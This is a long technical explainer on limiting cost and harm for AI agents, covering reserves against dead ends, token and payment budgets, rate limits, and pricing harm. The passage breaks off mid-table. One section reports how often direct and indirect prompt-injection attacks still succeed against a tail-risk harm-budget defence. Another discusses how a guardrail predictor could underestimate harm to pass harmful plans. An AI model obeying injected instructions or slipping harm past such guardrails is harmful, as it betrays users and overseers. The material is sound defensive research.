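Doing nothing uses up none of the remaining limit for an assistant deciding whether to buy concert tickets, but it uses up some for a car in traffic or an assistant whose user has authorised a direct debit. Brahmanage and Kumar, in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), call a state unrecoverable, or a dead end, if no sequence of future actions can prevent an eventual violation.

The balance check can make a breach of the cap unavoidable even if every action it allows fits within the remaining balance. Suppose the assistant has 400 dollars left, and the electricity company will collect 300 dollars this evening whatever the assistant does. The check allows a 150-dollar purchase at noon because the balance covers it. That leaves 250 dollars, so the evening debit breaks the cap. The check cannot refuse the debit because the assistant never proposes it.

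To avoid this, the check must reserve the least cost that is still unavoidable after the action:

$$\text{allow if } c(s,a) + m(s') \le b,$$

where *c*(*s*, *a*) is the cost of action *a* in state *s*, *s*′ is the state it leads to, and *m*(*s*′) is the lowest total cost the agent could still achieve from there. In the example, *m* is 300 dollars, so the check refuses the 150-dollar purchase (450 is more than 400) and would allow one for up to 100 dollars. If the next state is uncertain and the cap is hard, the condition has to hold for every state that could follow.

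If the agent can always choose an action that adds no harm, *m* is zero everywhere and the test becomes the plain balance check. McMahan and Zhu prove a version of this result, showing that under this condition the plain check never leads the agent into a state from which it can't stay within the cap.

An agent that paces its harm still needs the reserve. If the limit is 10 units of harm over ten steps, an agent that causes 1 unit at each of the first nine steps passes every pacing check. But it has only 1 unit left if the last step unavoidably causes 5.

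Dead ends can be hard to foresee even when the agent knows how much every future action will deduct. Suppose the assistant must pay bills of 300, 300, 200, 200 and 200 dollars, in that order, using two cards with a cap of 600 dollars each. The bills total 1,200 dollars, exactly the two caps combined. If the assistant puts one 300-dollar bill and one 200-dollar bill on each card, both cards have 100 dollars left and the final bill fits on neither. It should have put both 300-dollar bills on the same card, but the balance check would have allowed the second one on either card.

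This is an instance of the partition problem, which involves splitting a set of numbers into two groups with equal sums. McMahan and Zhu use it to prove that with two or more limits, finding any policy that stays within them is NP-hard. A designer can therefore calculate the exact reserve only in cases that are small or have a helpful structure. In other cases, the practical solution is to always allow the agent some action that uses little or none of what is left, such as postponing a bill or asking the user.

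### When the unavoidable cost depends on chance

The reserve is more complicated for expected-cost limits, because an unavoidable cost may arise in some runs and not in others. Brahmanage and Kumar's test allows an action if the minimum expected cost of that action and all later ones is at most the balance. When nothing is random, this is the same as the test in the previous formula, and subtracting each cost from the balance is enough to keep the limit, but it is not enough when outcomes are random.

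Consider an assistant with an average limit and 6 dollars left. It can accept a parcel for free, but half of all such parcels bring an unavoidable customs charge of 10 dollars. The least expected cost of accepting is therefore

$$0 + \tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 10 = 5 ,$$

which is less than 6, so the check allows it. Accepting costs nothing in itself, so exact deduction leaves the balance at 6 in both cases.

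If the charge arrives, the assistant needs at least 10 dollars and has 6, so no action passes the check. A designer might let it pay the charge anyway and spend nothing else. But if no charge arrives, the assistant may still spend all 6 dollars. Average spending could then reach ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 dollars, which is more than 6. The check allowed the parcel because no charge would arrive in half of all cases, and then allowed the assistant to spend that saving on something else.

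The corrected update in *Beyond Hard Constraints* prevents the agent from using the saving twice. Without discounting, it is

$$b' = m(s') + b - q(s,a),$$

where *b*′ is the new balance, *m*(*s*′) is now the least expected cost from the new state, and *q*(*s*, *a*) is the least expected cost of the action and everything after it. The difference *b* − *q* is the spare amount, here 6 − 5 = 1 dollar. The update gives the agent whatever the new state requires, plus the same spare amount as before.

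| Update rule | Balance if no charge arrives | Balance if the charge arrives | Highest possible average spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact deduction | 6 | 6, although at least 10 is due | 8 |
| Corrected update | 0 + 6 − 5 = 1 | 10 + 6 − 5 = 11 | 6 |

The corrected update works like insurance. It subtracts 5 dollars from the balance in lucky runs and adds 5 dollars in unlucky ones. The agent never gets stuck, and the average stays within the limit. If the action's outcome is certain, *q* equals the action's cost plus *m*(*s*′), and the formula reduces to plain subtraction.

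The guarantee holds only for average spending. In the bad case, the assistant may spend 11 dollars even though its balance was 6 just before. If the 6 dollars were a hard cap, the check would have to reserve the full 10 dollars and refuse the parcel. A limit that must hold anew after every possible history would also rule out the parcel.

The corrected check is also stricter than an average limit requires. With 4 dollars left, it rules out accepting any parcel, because accepting costs at least 5 dollars in expectation. Yet an assistant that accepted parcels with 80 percent probability, and otherwise spent nothing, would spend exactly 4 dollars on average. The check rules this out too because it tests each action separately, without averaging in the cheaper actions the assistant might choose instead.

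Brahmanage and Kumar compared their method with the best policy in a small grid world where that policy was known. Their method stayed within the average limit throughout. It earned slightly less reward than the best policy when movements were noisy, and the gap closed as the noise disappeared. They also trained agents from recorded data on 38 standard tasks, mostly simulated robots and cars, and the agents stayed within the average limit on every task.

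Individual results varied widely. On one robot task, the average cost was 0.79 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 2.10. Costs can't be negative, so with a spread that large, some results must have been well above the limit.

A test with real shipping data shows the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Brahmanage and Kumar trained agents on about two years of vessel movements in the Singapore Strait, with a cost for coming within 555 metres of another ship. In crowded traffic, the rate of these close encounters was 30 percent for human captains and 26 percent for agents trained with the new method. Those agents reached their destination 88 percent of the time. Agents trained with a competing method had a close-encounter rate of 11 percent but never reached their destination.

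### Earlier methods for learning agents

Before researchers gave learning agents a running balance, they tried to convert expected-cost limits into conditions on each state that an agent could check without remembering past costs. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) starts from a baseline policy that already stays within the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and the baseline has an expected cost of 6 over eight steps. The remaining 4 can be divided into an allowance of 0.5 per step. At each step, the agent may depart from the baseline if this raises the expected remaining cost, including later allowances, by no more than 0.5.

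The method is named after Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to track a quantity, such as energy, that a system continually loses. Here the quantity is an upper bound on the expected remaining harm. It starts at or below the limit, and each step's expected harm can be no larger than the expected drop in the bound. When the agent finds a better policy, that policy becomes the new baseline and the bound is recalculated. Every policy along the way keeps average harm within the limit, during training as well as afterwards.

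Chow and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to cross a grid while limiting how often it passed through obstacles. Older methods that replaced the total limit with cautious conditions on each step also stayed within the limit, but they barely improved on the starting policy. The Lyapunov method found policies that stayed within the limit and performed well at every obstacle density tested.

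Backward value functions, introduced in 2020, estimate the average harm an agent has caused by the time it reaches each state. The method adds this to the harm expected from that state onwards and requires the sum to stay within the limit. If half of all runs reach a state having caused 2 units of harm and the other half having caused 8, the method assigns 5 to all of them. That may be acceptable for a limit on average harm but not for a hard cap, since an agent that has already caused 8 units under a cap of 10 would exceed it by causing another 5.

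*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) replaces the estimate of the past with the actual balance. It adds the balance to what the agent observes and gives the agent an infinite penalty once the balance falls below zero. An agent that minimises its total penalty then has to keep the limit in every run, if that is possible. The method changes the training environment, not the learning algorithm, so it works with many existing algorithms. A trained agent can also work with a different limit, because the limit is its starting balance.

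In practice, learning algorithms can't handle infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite one, which makes the hard cap approximate. The agent may still gain by exceeding the limit if the benefit is large or the chance of an overrun is small. Sauté also has no separate check to block actions, so whether the agent stays within the limit depends on what it has learned.

A hard cap can be needlessly strict if only the average matters. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, gives an example with a cost limit of 4. One route has a cost of 3 and a reward of 3, while two others each have a cost of 5 and a reward of 8. Sauté permits only the first route. An agent that took the first route half the time and one of the others the rest of the time would average a cost of 4 and a reward of 5.5.

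### How estimation errors affect the limit

All these methods depend on estimates, but the plain balance check needs the fewest. It adds up the harm the agent has already done, so the only estimate it needs is an upper bound on the harm from the next action. Every method that looks further ahead also has to predict the harm from later actions, usually with a neural network trained on past runs.

Jiang and colleagues argue that such predictions are the main weakness of methods that turn a total limit into conditions on single steps. Underestimating costs leads the agent to exceed the limit, and overestimating them makes it too cautious. They therefore record the actual cost so far and penalise the agent in training only for runs that exceed the limit. This removes errors about costs already incurred, but the agent still has to learn which actions will lead to high costs later.

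Suppose the assistant in the parcel example estimates the chance of a customs charge at 40 percent when it is really 50 percent, and so calculates the least expected cost as 4 dollars instead of 5. The corrected update then sets the balance to 0 + 6 − 4 = 2 dollars without a charge and 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 dollars with one. True average spending can now reach 7 dollars, an overrun of 1 dollar, which equals the error in the calculated cost. Similar errors at later steps would add to the overrun. If the assistant instead estimated the chance at 70 percent, the calculated cost would be 7 dollars, and the parcel would fail the check even though the assistant could afford it.

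The Lyapunov method depends on an accurate estimate of the baseline's expected cost. If the true cost is 8 but the estimate is 6, the agent still divides an allowance of 4 among the steps and can reach an average of 12 when the limit is 10. When Chow and colleagues replace exact calculations with neural networks, they therefore claim that their policy-improvement method stays safe during training only if the approximation errors are low. With Sauté, a poor prediction makes the agent notice too late that its balance will run out.

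Random errors don't cancel out either, because the check is more likely to allow actions whose harm is underestimated. Suppose the balance is 6 and many actions each have a true least expected harm of 7, with estimates that are too low by 2 half the time and too high by 2 otherwise. The check refuses every action estimated at 9 and allows every action estimated at 5. The estimates are correct on average, yet every action that passes exceeds the balance. A buffer would have to be larger than 1 to stop these actions, and it would also block actions whose true harm is just below the limit.

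## Spending caps, rate limits and risk budgets for AI agents

A running balance is easiest to keep when each action's cost is known before the agent takes it. Many of an AI agent's steps are calls to a language model, and the provider charges for the text the model reads and writes. Nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has written it, so a budget system can set aside the most the call could cost and correct the balance afterwards, as in the earlier taxi example.

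### One paid call from start to finish

Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose an agent has spent $9.50 of a $10 budget. It is about to send a 20,000-token prompt to a model that costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written. The request limits the answer to 4,000 tokens.

1. The budget system estimates the greatest possible cost. Reading costs 0.10 dollars and writing at most 0.10, so the call can cost at most 0.20.
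2. It compares this with the remaining 0.50 dollars and reserves 0.20, which leaves 0.30 for other calls.
3. It sends the request, and the model writes an answer of 1,000 tokens.
4. It settles the difference. The true cost is 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125 dollars, so 0.075 of the reservation returns to the balance, which is now 0.375.

If *S* is the amount already spent, *R* the total of all open reservations and *r* the new reservation, the check is

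$$\text{allow if } S + R + r \le B .$$

As long as no call costs more than its reservation, settling a call can only lower *S* + *R*. Spending therefore never exceeds *B*.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists the conditions needed for reservations to be large enough. The estimate must not undercount the prompt, the provider must enforce the maximum answer length, and prices must stay the same during the session. The provider must also report usage accurately, because the refund in step 4 depends on that report. Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee because providers also charge for hidden reasoning, which the length limit may not cover. This reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer.

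### Two calls against the same balance

The check fails if two calls can read the balance before either one changes it. Suppose the payments assistant has spent 300 dollars of its 1,000-dollar daily limit, and two of its processes propose payments of 400 and 500 dollars at the same moment. Each payment fits within the remaining 700 dollars, so both pass the check and the day's spending reaches 1,200 dollars.

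1. The first process reads a balance of 700 dollars and passes, because 400 is less than 700.
2. The second process also reads 700 and passes, because 500 is less than 700.
3. The first process pays 400 dollars and records a new balance of 300.
4. The second process pays 500 dollars and records a new balance of 200, which it calculated from the 700 it read earlier.

The assistant has now spent 1,200 dollars, but its records show 200 dollars left. Each process would have behaved correctly if it had run alone.

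Khan reproduced this error with three AI agents sharing a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each agent made one call that cost 23 units. All three checked the budget before any had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials, but the trials were almost identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism without measuring how often it occurs in practice.

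The solution is to check the budget and reserve the amount in a single, indivisible (atomic) step. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) specifies a payment protocol for AI agents that works this way. A separate program, which the agent can't modify, does both without processing any other request in between. In the example above, the first payment would reserve 400 dollars, leaving only 300 for the second. Once the program has signed the payment, the reservation becomes a permanent deduction, even if the payment seems not to have gone through, because the agent could still submit the signed payment later.

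Open reservations can block calls that the budget could cover. When Khan's agents reserved money atomically, they stayed within 60 units, but only one of the three calls went ahead. The system reserved 31 units for that call, leaving too little (29) for another reservation of the same size. Once the first call had settled at 23 units, the balance would have been 37, so a second call could have passed if its agent had waited and tried again.

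Khan also tried giving each agent a fixed share of 20 units, but this blocked all three calls because each needed to reserve 31. With a budget of 100 units, each share was 33 and all three calls went ahead.

### Checks made after the call

Some systems record the cost of a call when it ends, without reserving any budget beforehand, and block further calls once the recorded total reaches the limit. If calls run one at a time, only one call can push the total over the limit. For example, an agent that has spent 9.99 of its 10 dollars may still start a call that costs 0.20.

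The overshoot grows with the number of simultaneous calls. If up to *n* calls can run at once and each costs at most *c*, the total stays below *B* + *nc*, because recorded spending was still below *B* when the system admitted the last call. With a budget of 10 dollars, 50 simultaneous calls and a maximum of 0.20 dollars per call, spending could reach almost 20 dollars.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that PayPal's gateway for AI models serves more than 12,000 developers and handles about 200 billion tokens a day. The gateway blocks a user whose recorded spending has reached a cap, but it records the cost of each call after the response, so a call can take the user past the cap. This overshoot is presumably too small to matter when a monthly allowance covers thousands of small calls. It matters much more when one call can use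 a large part of the budget.

A system also can't rely on stopping a call once it has used up the remaining money. Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that the full cost of a model call is known only after the call returns. Even services that stream the answer report the total at the end. The user's software can close the connection early, but Khan notes that the final usage report may then never arrive, leaving the budget system with no total to deduct.

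Ye and Tan's system halts an agent between calls. In one of 50 trials with a team of three research agents, it stopped an agent with a 40,000-token budget only after the agent had used 56,000 tokens. Ye and Tan still report no violations of their "conservation law", because that result concerns how the system divides the total budget among the agents. The shares can add up to the right total even if one agent exceeds its share.

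The system can guarantee a spending limit for a single call because the provider enforces a maximum answer length. That maximum puts an upper bound on the call's cost, which the system can reserve before it knows the actual cost.

An agent's software sometimes crashes after sending a request but before learning whether the action took place. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that records the intended action and reserves the budget before sending anything. After a crash, the system marks the outcome as unknown and does not automatically resend the request. It may ask the provider for a receipt if the provider supports this. Keeping the reservation until the outcome is clear is the safe choice, because releasing it would let the agent spend money that may already be gone.

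### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 software projects on GitHub for reports of AI agents that exceeded their budgets or had none, using terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidates, Khan kept 110, dated 2023 to 2026: 63 confirmed overruns, 28 cases in which developers acknowledged a missing or broken budget function, 14 requests for such a function, and five borderline cases.

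The most common cause, in 27 of the 110 cases, was an agent repeating a failed step. In another 22, the software reported costs wrongly or not at all. Prompts that kept growing caused 13 cases, and stored data that multiplied costs caused another 13. In 12 cases the software had no working budget function, and in 11 an agent passed work to several others without controlling their combined spending. The remaining 12 involved either media, such as images, that used far more text than expected or settings that the software ignored without warning.

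These counts are rough, because a second reader who independently sorted the cases agreed with Khan on the cause only moderately often. They also cover all 110 cases, not just the 63 confirmed overruns.

The largest loss in the catalogue was about 2,150 dollars, and one user of the programming agent Claude Code lost 235 dollars in four days. Ye and Tan also cite a case from outside the catalogue, in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of 47,000 dollars. No single call in such a loop needs to be expensive, so limiting the loss requires a cap on total spending.

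Khan chose many of the projects in the catalogue because users had complained about costs, so it can't show how common overruns are. To test whether the problem extends further, Khan examined 20 popular projects chosen without regard to such complaints and found candidate cases in 12, though only one person classified those cases.

### How cautious the estimate should be

Khan tested several budget systems on an agent that repeatedly retries a failing database task, with a cap of 0.54 cents. One, a simple simulation, reserved money before each call but estimated the cost with a crude formula that undercounted prompts containing tool descriptions. Average spending reached 168 percent of the cap with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 153 percent with Llama 3.3 70B, but was 70 percent with GPT-4o mini.

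A second version estimated the cost from the length of the entire request and never exceeded the cap. But its estimate was cautious enough to block work at this small cap. It used only 34 percent of the cap with Llama, 12 percent with GPT-4o mini and none with Claude, where it blocked the first call.

Cautious reservations can block tasks that the budget could cover. In a test with a cap of 5 cents and 40 tasks, the system let the agent complete 22 tasks for a total of 4.04 cents, then blocked the other 18. The remaining 0.96 cents could have paid for about five more tasks at the typical cost of about 0.18 cents each. But the system reserved 5.64 times the true cost on average, or about 1.04 cents per task, which was slightly more than what was left.

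A more precise estimate wastes less of the budget but takes longer. Khan's standard method reserved a median of 2.5 times the true cost, and a method that adjusted to earlier calls reserved 2.1 times. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the reservation close to the true cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

Even with a good estimate, an agent can exceed its budget if the final settlement understates the cost, because the budget system then returns money the agent has already spent. In a simulation where the provider reported only half of the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap, and the average overshoot across all sessions was 14 percent. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 138 percent. Comparing the records with the true bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23 percent.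 A designer could also avoid the problem by never returning any part of a reservation, but much of the budget would then go unused.

### Payments with a price known in advance

An agent doesn't need the estimate if the seller states a fixed price first. The x402 protocol builds this into ordinary web requests. The seller's server answers a request with status code 402, "Payment Required", and the price. The agent then pays and sends the request again with proof of payment.

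*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) adapts this pattern to bank payments and adds a spending policy. The system checks each payment request before any money moves and blocks it if it exceeds $10 or would bring the day's total above $100. The experiments used simulated payments.

Across six scenarios, the policy reduced spending per trial from 550 to 400 dollars. The "overspending" scenario accounted for 50 dollars of this saving. The other 100 came from the "normal" scenario, in which an agent made 20 requests at 10 dollars each and the system blocked the last ten. The "normal" agent tried to spend more than the "overspending" agent, which made only 15 requests. The saving therefore shows that the cap worked, but not that it prevented waste. A lower cap would have saved more by blocking more legitimate requests.

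Over two trials, the system blocked 70 requests with the spending policy on. Twenty came from the normal scenario and ten from the overspending one. The other 40 used forged or recycled proofs of payment, which the system also blocked with the policy off.

APEX also lets an agent retry a payment whose outcome is unknown, for example after a lost connection, without risking a double payment. The agent attaches an identifier, called an idempotency key, to each payment. If it repeats the payment with the same key, the system returns the earlier result instead of charging again.

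Payment protocols differ in where they enforce the limit. ATXP, which Khan describes, gives each agent a wallet and rejects further requests when the wallet is empty. This caps the agent's losses at roughly the amount in the wallet, although a request already in progress can exceed it. AESP checks each payment against the user's rules before signing it, but keeps a separate total for each currency or digital token. A user who sets a daily limit of $1,000 in each of two dollar-backed tokens therefore allows the agent to spend $2,000 a day.

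### Fixed windows, rolling windows and token buckets

A spending cap limits how much an agent spends but not how fast. Wang gives the example of an agent that may make payments only during certain hours. It can prepare many payments in advance and, when those hours begin, spend the rest of its daily budget within seconds, before a person can react. A rate limit slows the spending.

The simplest rate limit uses a fixed window, such as 100 calls per clock hour. Like a daily spending limit that resets at midnight, it permits twice the stated amount around the reset. An agent could make 100 calls at 9:59 and another 100 at 10:01.

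A rolling 60-minute window prevents this, but the agent can still make all 100 calls within a second.

A token bucket limits short bursts as well. (These tokens are permits and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that model providers charge for.) The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens per hour until it is full. Each call removes one token, and the agent has to wait if the bucket is empty. In any period of *t* hours, the number of calls is at most

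$$b + rt ,$$

because the bucket contains at most *b* tokens at the start of the period and gains at most *rt* during it. A designer who wants no more than 100 calls in any hour could choose *b* = 10 and *r* = 90.

| Rate limit | Most calls in any 5 minutes | Most calls in any 60 minutes | Most calls in any 24 hours | What the system must store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 100 per clock hour | 200 | 200 | 2,500 | One count and the current hour |
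| Rolling window, 100 per 60 minutes | 100 | 100 | 2,400 | The times of the last 100 calls |
| Token bucket, *b* = 10 and *r* = 90 | 17 | 100 | 2,170 | The number of tokens and the time of the last update |

The bucket controls bursts more strictly, but an agent that works steadily can make only 90 calls an hour instead of 100, and one that needs 50 calls at once has to spread them over almost half an hour.

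Limits on the number of calls are a poor substitute for limits on spending. In Khan's test with the cap of 0.54 cents, a four-turn limit in the agent framework AutoGen held spending to 32 percent of the cap with GPT-4o mini. With Claude Haiku 4.5, spending reached 908 percent of the cap under the same limit because the calls cost far more.

A bucket can hold dollars instead. If the payments assistant's bucket holds up to 300 dollars and gains 700 dollars a day, the assistant can spend at most 1,000 dollars in any 24 hours. It can spend at most 300 dollars at once, and after that only about 29 dollars an hour. The capacity must be at least the largest payment the assistant needs to make. With a capacity of 200 dollars, the assistant could never pay a 300-dollar electricity bill, however long it waited.

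AESP, like Circle, limits spending over several time windows. It has rolling limits for 24 hours and seven days, and a limit for each calendar month. The rolling limits restrict how much an agent can spend in the days around the end of a month, when the monthly limit resets.

The PayPal gateway applies spending caps over fixed calendar days, weeks and months. A new cap counts what a user spent earlier in the current period, so a monthly cap introduced on the 20th can block someone immediately. PayPal therefore tests new caps in "shadow mode", in which the gateway calculates whom a cap would affect but blocks nobody.

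### Budgets of estimated harm

The same methods can limit harm instead of money, but no bill shows how much of a harm budget an action has used. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong address, someone has to decide how many units of harm to assign to that mistake, and the check needs an estimate before the agent acts.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, propose such a budget for agents that attackers may try to manipulate. It gives the whole run a shared budget *B* and works as follows:

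1. The agent proposes an action, such as using a particular tool.
2. The system samples several possible results of the action.
3. It gives each result a harm score. Fixed rules look for warning signs, such as passwords or unknown recipients, and a separate AI service judges the risk in context.
4. It calculates a weighted average of the worst results, in which worse results receive more weight.
5. It compares this average with the remaining budget.

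After the action, the system deducts the harm score of what actually happened. The average in step 4 is a spectral risk measure:

$$M(C) = \int_{\alpha}^{1} \sigma(u)\, F_C^{-1}(u)\, du .$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction *u* of outcomes does not exceed. If α = 0.9, the measure includes only the worst tenth of outcomes. The weights σ(*u*) add up to 1 and increase towards the worst outcomes. Pan and colleagues chose this measure because an ordinary average can be low even when rare outcomes are disastrous.

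The experiments compared the method with existing defences on attacks that place malicious instructions in the user's request (direct) or in material that the agent reads (indirect). The results for two open models from 2024 were:

| Model and attack | Successful attacks without a defence | Best competing defence | Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, direct | 87.75% | 71.25% | 43.50% |
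| Llama 3 70B, indirect | 45.50% | 34.50% | 13.95% |
| Qwen2 72B, direct | 94.50% | 56.20% | 48.35% |
| Qwen2 72B, indirect | 23.75% | 17.50% | 17.05% |

The method did best in all four comparisons, though only barely in the last one, and more than four in ten direct attacks still succeeded. It did not make Llama less useful on tasks without an attack, which Llama completed 58.25 percent of the time with the method and 55.50 percent with no defence. The attack results measure how often attacks succeed, which doesn't establish whether harm stays within the budget.

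### Why passing every step is not enough

Pan and colleagues state the limit for the whole run as *M*(*C*) ≤ *B*, where *C* is the run's total harm. At each step, the system instead tests whether the tail risk of the next action fits in the remaining budget. The system can pass this test at every step and still violate the limit for the whole run, as a small example shows.

Suppose the budget is 10 units of harm and risk is measured in the simplest way, as the equally weighted average harm across the worst tenth of outcomes. An action has a 5 percent chance of causing 20 units of harm and otherwise causes none. Half of the worst tenth of outcomes involve 20 units of harm and the other half involve none, so the action's tail risk is exactly 10 units and it passes.

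In 95 percent of runs, the action causes no harm. The system deducts nothing, the budget is still 10, and the agent may take the same action again. The chance that at least one of the two actions causes harm is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent. Almost the entire worst tenth of runs now costs 20, and its average is

$$\frac{9.75 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 0}{10} = 19.5 .$$

Both actions passed, but the tail risk of the whole run is almost twice the budget. If the agent may take the action three times, more than a tenth of runs cause harm and the tail risk reaches 20.

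Giving more weight to the worst outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Even then, a single action that rarely causes 20 units of harm has a tail risk below 20, and a designer might set the budget at that lower value. If the agent repeats the action often enough, at least a tenth of runs will include the harm, and the tail risk will be 20 whatever the weights are, which exceeds the budget.

The method treats risk like money. It compares the possible harm with the balance before the action and deducts only the actual harm afterwards. This is correct for money, because a call that costs less than expected leaves more in the account. But an agent that takes a 5 percent risk and causes no harm has still used part of its risk allowance. The customs charge in the earlier parcel example showed the same error for expected costs. Here, deducting the tail risk of 10 after the first action, whatever its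 outcome, would leave nothing for the second.

The estimate can also miss rare harm. If the system samples ten possible results of the action above, there is a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of them includes the harm. The estimated tail risk is then zero, and the action would pass even with a budget close to zero.

### One threshold per query and one for the whole deployment

Another way to budget harm is to limit its probability. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose an AI system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. It can serve as a guardrail by predicting how likely a proposed answer or action is to cause a specified harm. If the predicted probability is too high, the system withholds the answer.

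The guardrail compares the risk of harm if the agent acts with the risk if it abstains. It measures both in log-odds, which for a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if acting raises the log-odds by more than a threshold α. With α = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, acting may at most double the odds of harm. A risk of 1 in 100,000 without the answer may then rise to about 2 in 100,000, and a risk of 10 percent may rise to 18 percent. The same threshold therefore permits a much larger absolute increase in risk when the situation is already dangerous.

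For the whole deployment, Bengio and colleagues use a separate threshold that depends on a parameter called *A*-safe. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the probability of the harmful event above this threshold. Two thresholds are necessary because small risks add up, as they do over the payments assistant's 200 actions.

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem concerns the deployment threshold and states that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate the harm of many answers in a coordinated way, and they argue that very few possible predictors do this. Training also never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it does not directly favour the dangerous ones.

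This argument addresses a predictor that systematically misjudges harm. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse by people. Even a perfectly accurate predictor would not keep total harm low on its own, because it would approve every answer that passes the threshold, however many there are. A designer would still have to give each answer a fixed share of the permitted risk, or subtract each predicted risk from a shared balance and stop when it runs out.

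## Charging for harm instead of rationing it, and the case of radiation dose

Fixed shares and running balances don't account for how useful an action is. That is why buying 900-dollar concert tickets could block paying a 300-dollar electricity bill in the earlier example.

With a price on harm, the check compares a payment's benefit with a charge of λ per unit of cost. Suppose the tickets are worth 1,000 dollars to the user, paying the bill is worth 900 because it prevents a disconnection, and λ is 2. The check refuses the tickets, because the charge for them is 1,800 dollars, and allows the bill, because the charge for it is 600. The order of the two payments makes no difference, and the check needs no record of earlier spending.

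### Where the price comes from

Suppose an agent can choose among *n* actions, where action *i* has benefit $b_i$ and cost $c_i$. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the agent takes the action and 0 otherwise. The agent wants the greatest total benefit within the limit *B*:

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i x_i \le B .$$

The limit ties the actions together, because accepting one leaves less for the others. Now remove the limit and charge λ for each unit of cost instead. The agent then maximises

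$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (b_i - \lambda c_i)\, x_i .$$

Each term involves only one action, so the agent can decide on each separately. It should accept action $i$ if $b_i > \lambda c_i$, which is the price rule.

If the accepted actions use exactly *B*, no other choice within the limit can do better. The price rule maximises benefit after charges, so any alternative has at most the same benefit after charges. Its charges are also no higher, because its total harm is at most *B*. Its benefit before charges therefore can't be larger.

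The right price depends on what else the agent could do with its allowance. If one more unit of allowance would let it gain 3 units of benefit elsewhere, an action that uses a unit should bring at least 3.

### Jobs that cannot be split

The proof requires a price at which the accepted actions use exactly the whole limit, and such a price may not exist. Suppose the limit is 4 units of harm and there are three jobs. Job A has a benefit of 10 and does 3 units of harm, while B and C each have a benefit of 6 and do 2 units of harm. The best choice is B and C, which together have a benefit of 12 and do 4 units of harm. A alone has a benefit of only 10, and combining it with B or C would do 5 units of harm, which is over the limit.

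| Price per unit of cost | Jobs that pass | Total cost | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3⅓ | None | 0 | 0 |
| Between 3 and 3⅓ | A | 3 | 10 |
| Below 3 | A, B and C | 7 | 22 |

No price selects B and C without A. Job A brings 3⅓ units of benefit per unit of harm and the others bring 3, so any price low enough to select B and C also selects A. B and C are better because together they fill the limit exactly, which a price per unit of harm doesn't reflect.

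Adding a running balance keeps the total within 4, but an early choice can still prevent a better combination later. If the price is below 3 and A arrives first, the agent takes A and misses B and C.

The loss is small when each action uses only a small part of the limit. If the agent accepts jobs in order of benefit per unit of harm and stops at the first one that doesn't fit, its total benefit falls short of the best possible by less than the benefit of that one job. This shortfall matters much more with three large jobs than with thousands of small ones.

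### Randomising between policies

Under an expected-cost limit, the agent can fill the gap by randomizing. It does job A every day and tosses a coin to decide whether to do B as well. The cost is 3 on half the days and 5 on the others, so it averages 4. The benefit averages 13, which is more than the 12 from doing B and C every day.

Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the same idea for agents whose actions affect later states. The agent draws one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout, an arrangement they call a mixing policy. They also stress that even at the right price, a policy can have the highest benefit after charges without solving the original problem. In the example, the right price is 3, where B and C break even. Doing A alone, A with one other job, or all three jobs leaves a benefit of 1 after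 charges. These options cause harm of 3, 5 and 7, and only a suitable mixture averages 4.

The extra benefit comes from breaking the limit on half of all days, so a hard cap rules this solution out. Chen and colleagues recall the general result that the best value under an average limit is an upper bound on what any policy can achieve when the limit must hold in every run. Here the bound is 13, and the best value under the hard cap is 12.

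Prices are still useful for problems with hard limits, because they let a designer split a large problem into parts. If several products share one budget, the number of joint decisions grows exponentially with the number of products. Putting a price on the budget lets the designer solve a small problem for each product separately, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of products. Chen and colleagues tested this on a scheduling problem in which each group of servers had a hard capacity. They adapted the priced solution to respect the capacities, and it matched or outperformed the leading existing methods.

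### Finding the price

A small error in the price can have a large effect. In the example, the agent does only job A at a price of 3.1, for a total cost of 3, but does all three jobs at 2.9, for a total cost of 7. An error in forecasting the number of offers is just as harmful. If a price keeps average spending at 1,000 dollars on days with 20 offers, a day with 60 similar offers costs about 3,000 dollars, even though every payment passes the check.

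Usually, the designer adjusts the price after seeing the total, raising it if the total was above the limit and lowering it if the total was below. Suppose the three jobs return every day, the price starts at 2.9, and each day it changes by a tenth of the difference between the total and the limit of 4.

| Day | Price | Jobs that pass | Cost | Benefit | Change in price |
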